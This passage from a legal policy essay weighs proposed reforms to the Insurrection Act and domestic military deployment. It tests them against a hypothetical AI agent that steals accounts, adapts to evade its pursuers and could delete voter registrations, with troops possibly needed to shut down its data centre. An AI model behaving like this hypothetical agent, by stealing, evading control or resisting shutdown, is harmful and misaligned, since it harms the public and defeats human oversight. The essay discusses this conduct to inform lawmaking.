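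He recommends that Congress investigate before it drafts legislation. A Senate committee spent about two years in the 1970s collecting the laws, court decisions and government practices related to national emergencies, and its work led to the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A similar inquiry could reveal the legal theories, some of which may be secret, that military lawyers already use for cyber operations.

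### The case for leaving presidents more room

Fishman defends the present Act largely on its record. He argues that the feared abuse hasn't happened and that a narrower law might fail in the next crisis. This argument can hold even if some past invocations were unwise.

The best reason to take that view seriously is that emergencies are unpredictable. The Brennan Center for Justice (2024), which favours reform, accepts the basic premise of emergency powers, which is that nobody can foresee every emergency and changing the law during one may take too long.

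Goitein and Nunn try to meet this objection by focusing on effects. Their obstruction trigger depends on whether civilians can still enforce the law and whether the public is in immediate danger, so it doesn't require a "combination" or a "conspiracy". They also let the president decide the number of troops, the weapons and the technology. Their answer is reasonable and suits new technology better than either the current wording or a list of disasters.

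The second objection is that state governments may themselves be the problem. Eisenhower couldn't have enforced desegregation in Little Rock if he had needed the governor's consent. All the main proposals preserve the president's power to act without that consent. Goitein and Nunn would leave the trigger on constitutional rights almost unchanged, adding only an explicit reference to voting rights.

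Ordinary violence is a harder case. Suppose an AI system causes a long blackout, looters overwhelm the police, and the governor refuses help because of a quarrel with the president. Goitein and Nunn would let the president act because the state had failed. The 2025 Senate bill would generally require a request from the governor or a supermajority of the legislature, unless the disorder also obstructed federal law or deprived people of constitutional rights. The bill better protects states from unwanted deployments, but it could leave residents without help.

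None of the plans would make a president wait for Congress or a court before sending troops, though opponents also worry about delay. Under Goitein and Nunn's version, the president would consult Congress first only when possible, and the report to Congress could follow within four hours. The president also wouldn't have to first try alternatives that would clearly fail.

The delay argument is stronger against the seven-day limit. Under the 2025 bill, a House committee could spend three days on the resolution, and the House couldn't take it up until its third sitting day after that. If members went home for the weekend, the deadline could pass before they voted. But the bill lets the president issue a new proclamation if the facts change materially, so the greater danger is probably a deployment that lasts too long.

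There is good evidence for automatic expiry. The National Emergencies Act relied on Congress to end emergencies, which it rarely did. By the end of 2024, the average declared emergency had lasted nearly a decade, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. Congress should have met more than 90 times to consider ending emergencies, but before 2019 members had introduced only one resolution to end one. Ending an emergency usually requires the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. If deployments expired automatically, the president would have to persuade Congress to continue them.

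A constitutional objection remains. Fishman relies on a 1957 Justice Department opinion that expressed "grave doubts" that Congress could limit a president's power to enforce the laws and keep the peace. Goitein and Nunn reply that the Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to provide for calling out the militia to suppress insurrections and execute the laws. Their argument is stronger than Fishman's on domestic law enforcement, but Congress would have less power to restrict a president who was repelling an actual attack.

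Mirasola raises a difficulty that should worry reformers more, which is that government lawyers look for constitutional power when a statute is too strict. Soon after 1878, officials feared that obeying the Posse Comitatus Act would leave the western territories lawless, because there were too few marshals. The military's claim to emergency authority grew out of that fear. A law that flatly barred a military engineer from disconnecting a server while patients were dying could produce another such claim.

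### The proposals in the example case

None of the main plans would take away much of the technical help hospitals need. Cyber Command could still advise staff and lend equipment, and it could probably remove the agent with a hospital's consent, because none of that depends on the Insurrection Act. Goitein and Nunn's proposed ban on using section 502(f) covers unrest and obstruction of law, so Guard specialists could probably still repair hospital networks under a governor's command.

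Schiff's rule on evidence would make those specialists more careful. If they violated the Posse Comitatus Act while copying the agent's files, prosecutors could lose the evidence against anyone who turned out to be controlling the agent. That might encourage the military to leave evidence collection to the FBI from the start.

The proposals differ much more if the data centre refuses to cooperate. The CIVIL Act would keep "unlawful obstructions" in section 252, so a president could still argue that software was obstructing the law, though judges would have more freedom to reject the argument. The American Law Institute group would delete both that term and "combinations", which would probably leave the president with no grounds for invoking the Insurrection Act if the agent were acting alone.

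One trigger in the 2025 Senate bill applies when "private actors" obstruct federal law, put the public in immediate danger and overwhelm the authorities by their numbers, force or capacity. A court would probably read "private actors" as people and companies, not software. But the bill wouldn't require a conspiracy, so one person using a hundred copies of an AI agent could qualify more easily than under the present Act.

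Another trigger in the bill covers an obstruction of law that deprives people of a constitutional right when the authorities are unable or unwilling to protect it. This trigger doesn't mention actors, so if an AI agent deleted one community's voter registrations and neither state nor federal civilian officials could restore them in time, a president might be able to use troops even though no human had planned the deletion. The thefts in the example case wouldn't meet this condition.

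Even where a trigger applied, the president's proclamation would have to order "the lawbreakers to disperse peaceably", which suits an AI agent no better than the present wording. But the head of the relevant service would have to certify that the troops were trained and equipped for the mission, so officials would at least have to consider whether an infantry company knew how to disconnect a server hall without damaging the hospital records stored there.

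The bill would create a loophole by allowing a new proclamation based on a "material and significant change" to start another seven-day period without a vote. Because an AI agent that adapts to its pursuers constantly changes the facts, a president could cite each new set of stolen accounts and keep troops in place for weeks, unless a judge decided that these changes weren't significant enough. Congress could close the loophole by allowing only one new proclamation for the same incident.

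To test the law against deliberate misuse, suppose a president claimed, shortly before an election, that the agent had reached the servers holding a state's voter rolls, and sent troops to secure them. Mirasola notes that the law keeping troops away from polling places doesn't mention such servers. Another law bars the military from altering the rolls or interfering with the count, but the soldiers' presence alone could frighten voters. He knew of no attempt to modernise these laws.

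The 2025 bill would require the Attorney General to certify that civilian options had failed or would probably fail. Individuals and state or local governments could also sue, according to Sen. Blumenthal's office in *Blumenthal, Padilla and Schiff Introduce Legislation to Limit Unchecked Presidential Authority*. Those checks would help against an open deployment, though seven days might be long enough to do the damage. They would help much less if the president relied on the protective power instead of invoking the Insurrection Act. Goitein and Nunn's proposal to ban inherent-power deployments and Braver's proposal to limit the protective power address that problem more directly.

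A secret operation is even harder to prevent. If Cyber Command entered private servers on the theory that it was serving a military purpose, the president wouldn't issue a proclamation, no seven-day period would begin, and the owner wouldn't know to sue. Congress could require the military to notify the owner and a judge soon after entering any private American system without consent. The notice could stay sealed while the agent was active.

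### An exception for cyberattacks or AI

The 2020 and 2025 bills described above don't include an exception for cyberattacks or AI like the one for weapons of mass destruction, and neither do the plans of the Brennan Center and the American Law Institute group. Mirasola doesn't mention a proposal for one in his account of recent reform efforts either. But he considers the statutes on those weapons the most balanced model for domestic military help, because they let troops enforce the law only when civilians can't.

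Congress could adapt that model. The Attorney General would ask for help, and both the Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense would have to find that an attack on computer systems endangered lives and that civilians couldn't contain it. Troops could then isolate or disable the attacking software on systems named in the order. A test based on danger to life would work better than one based on AI involvement, because responders may not know for days whether a person or a program is behind an attack.

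The weapons statutes have weaknesses that a new exception shouldn't copy. They leave the decision to two officials who both answer to the president, and they don't set a fixed time limit or require a judge's approval. According to Mirasola, the joint regulations that were supposed to define what troops may do apparently don't exist. An exception for cyberattacks should therefore contain its own limits and not wait for the two departments to write them. A judge could review each order within a day or two, and the power could expire after a week.

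A reasonable argument against creating the exception at all is that cyberattacks are far more common than nerve gas attacks, so officials could come to treat each serious ransomware case as an emergency. Congress could instead give the FBI and Homeland Security more specialists and let the military keep lending equipment and advice. In the example case, that would probably be enough unless only the military had the skills for the shutdown.

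An exception for soldiers also wouldn't give anyone the power to close a private data centre. The shutdown bill of July 2026 would create that power, but only for the largest AI companies' systems. Before deciding whether soldiers should help carry out a shutdown, Congress would do better to decide who may order one and widen that power to cover firms like the one in the example case.
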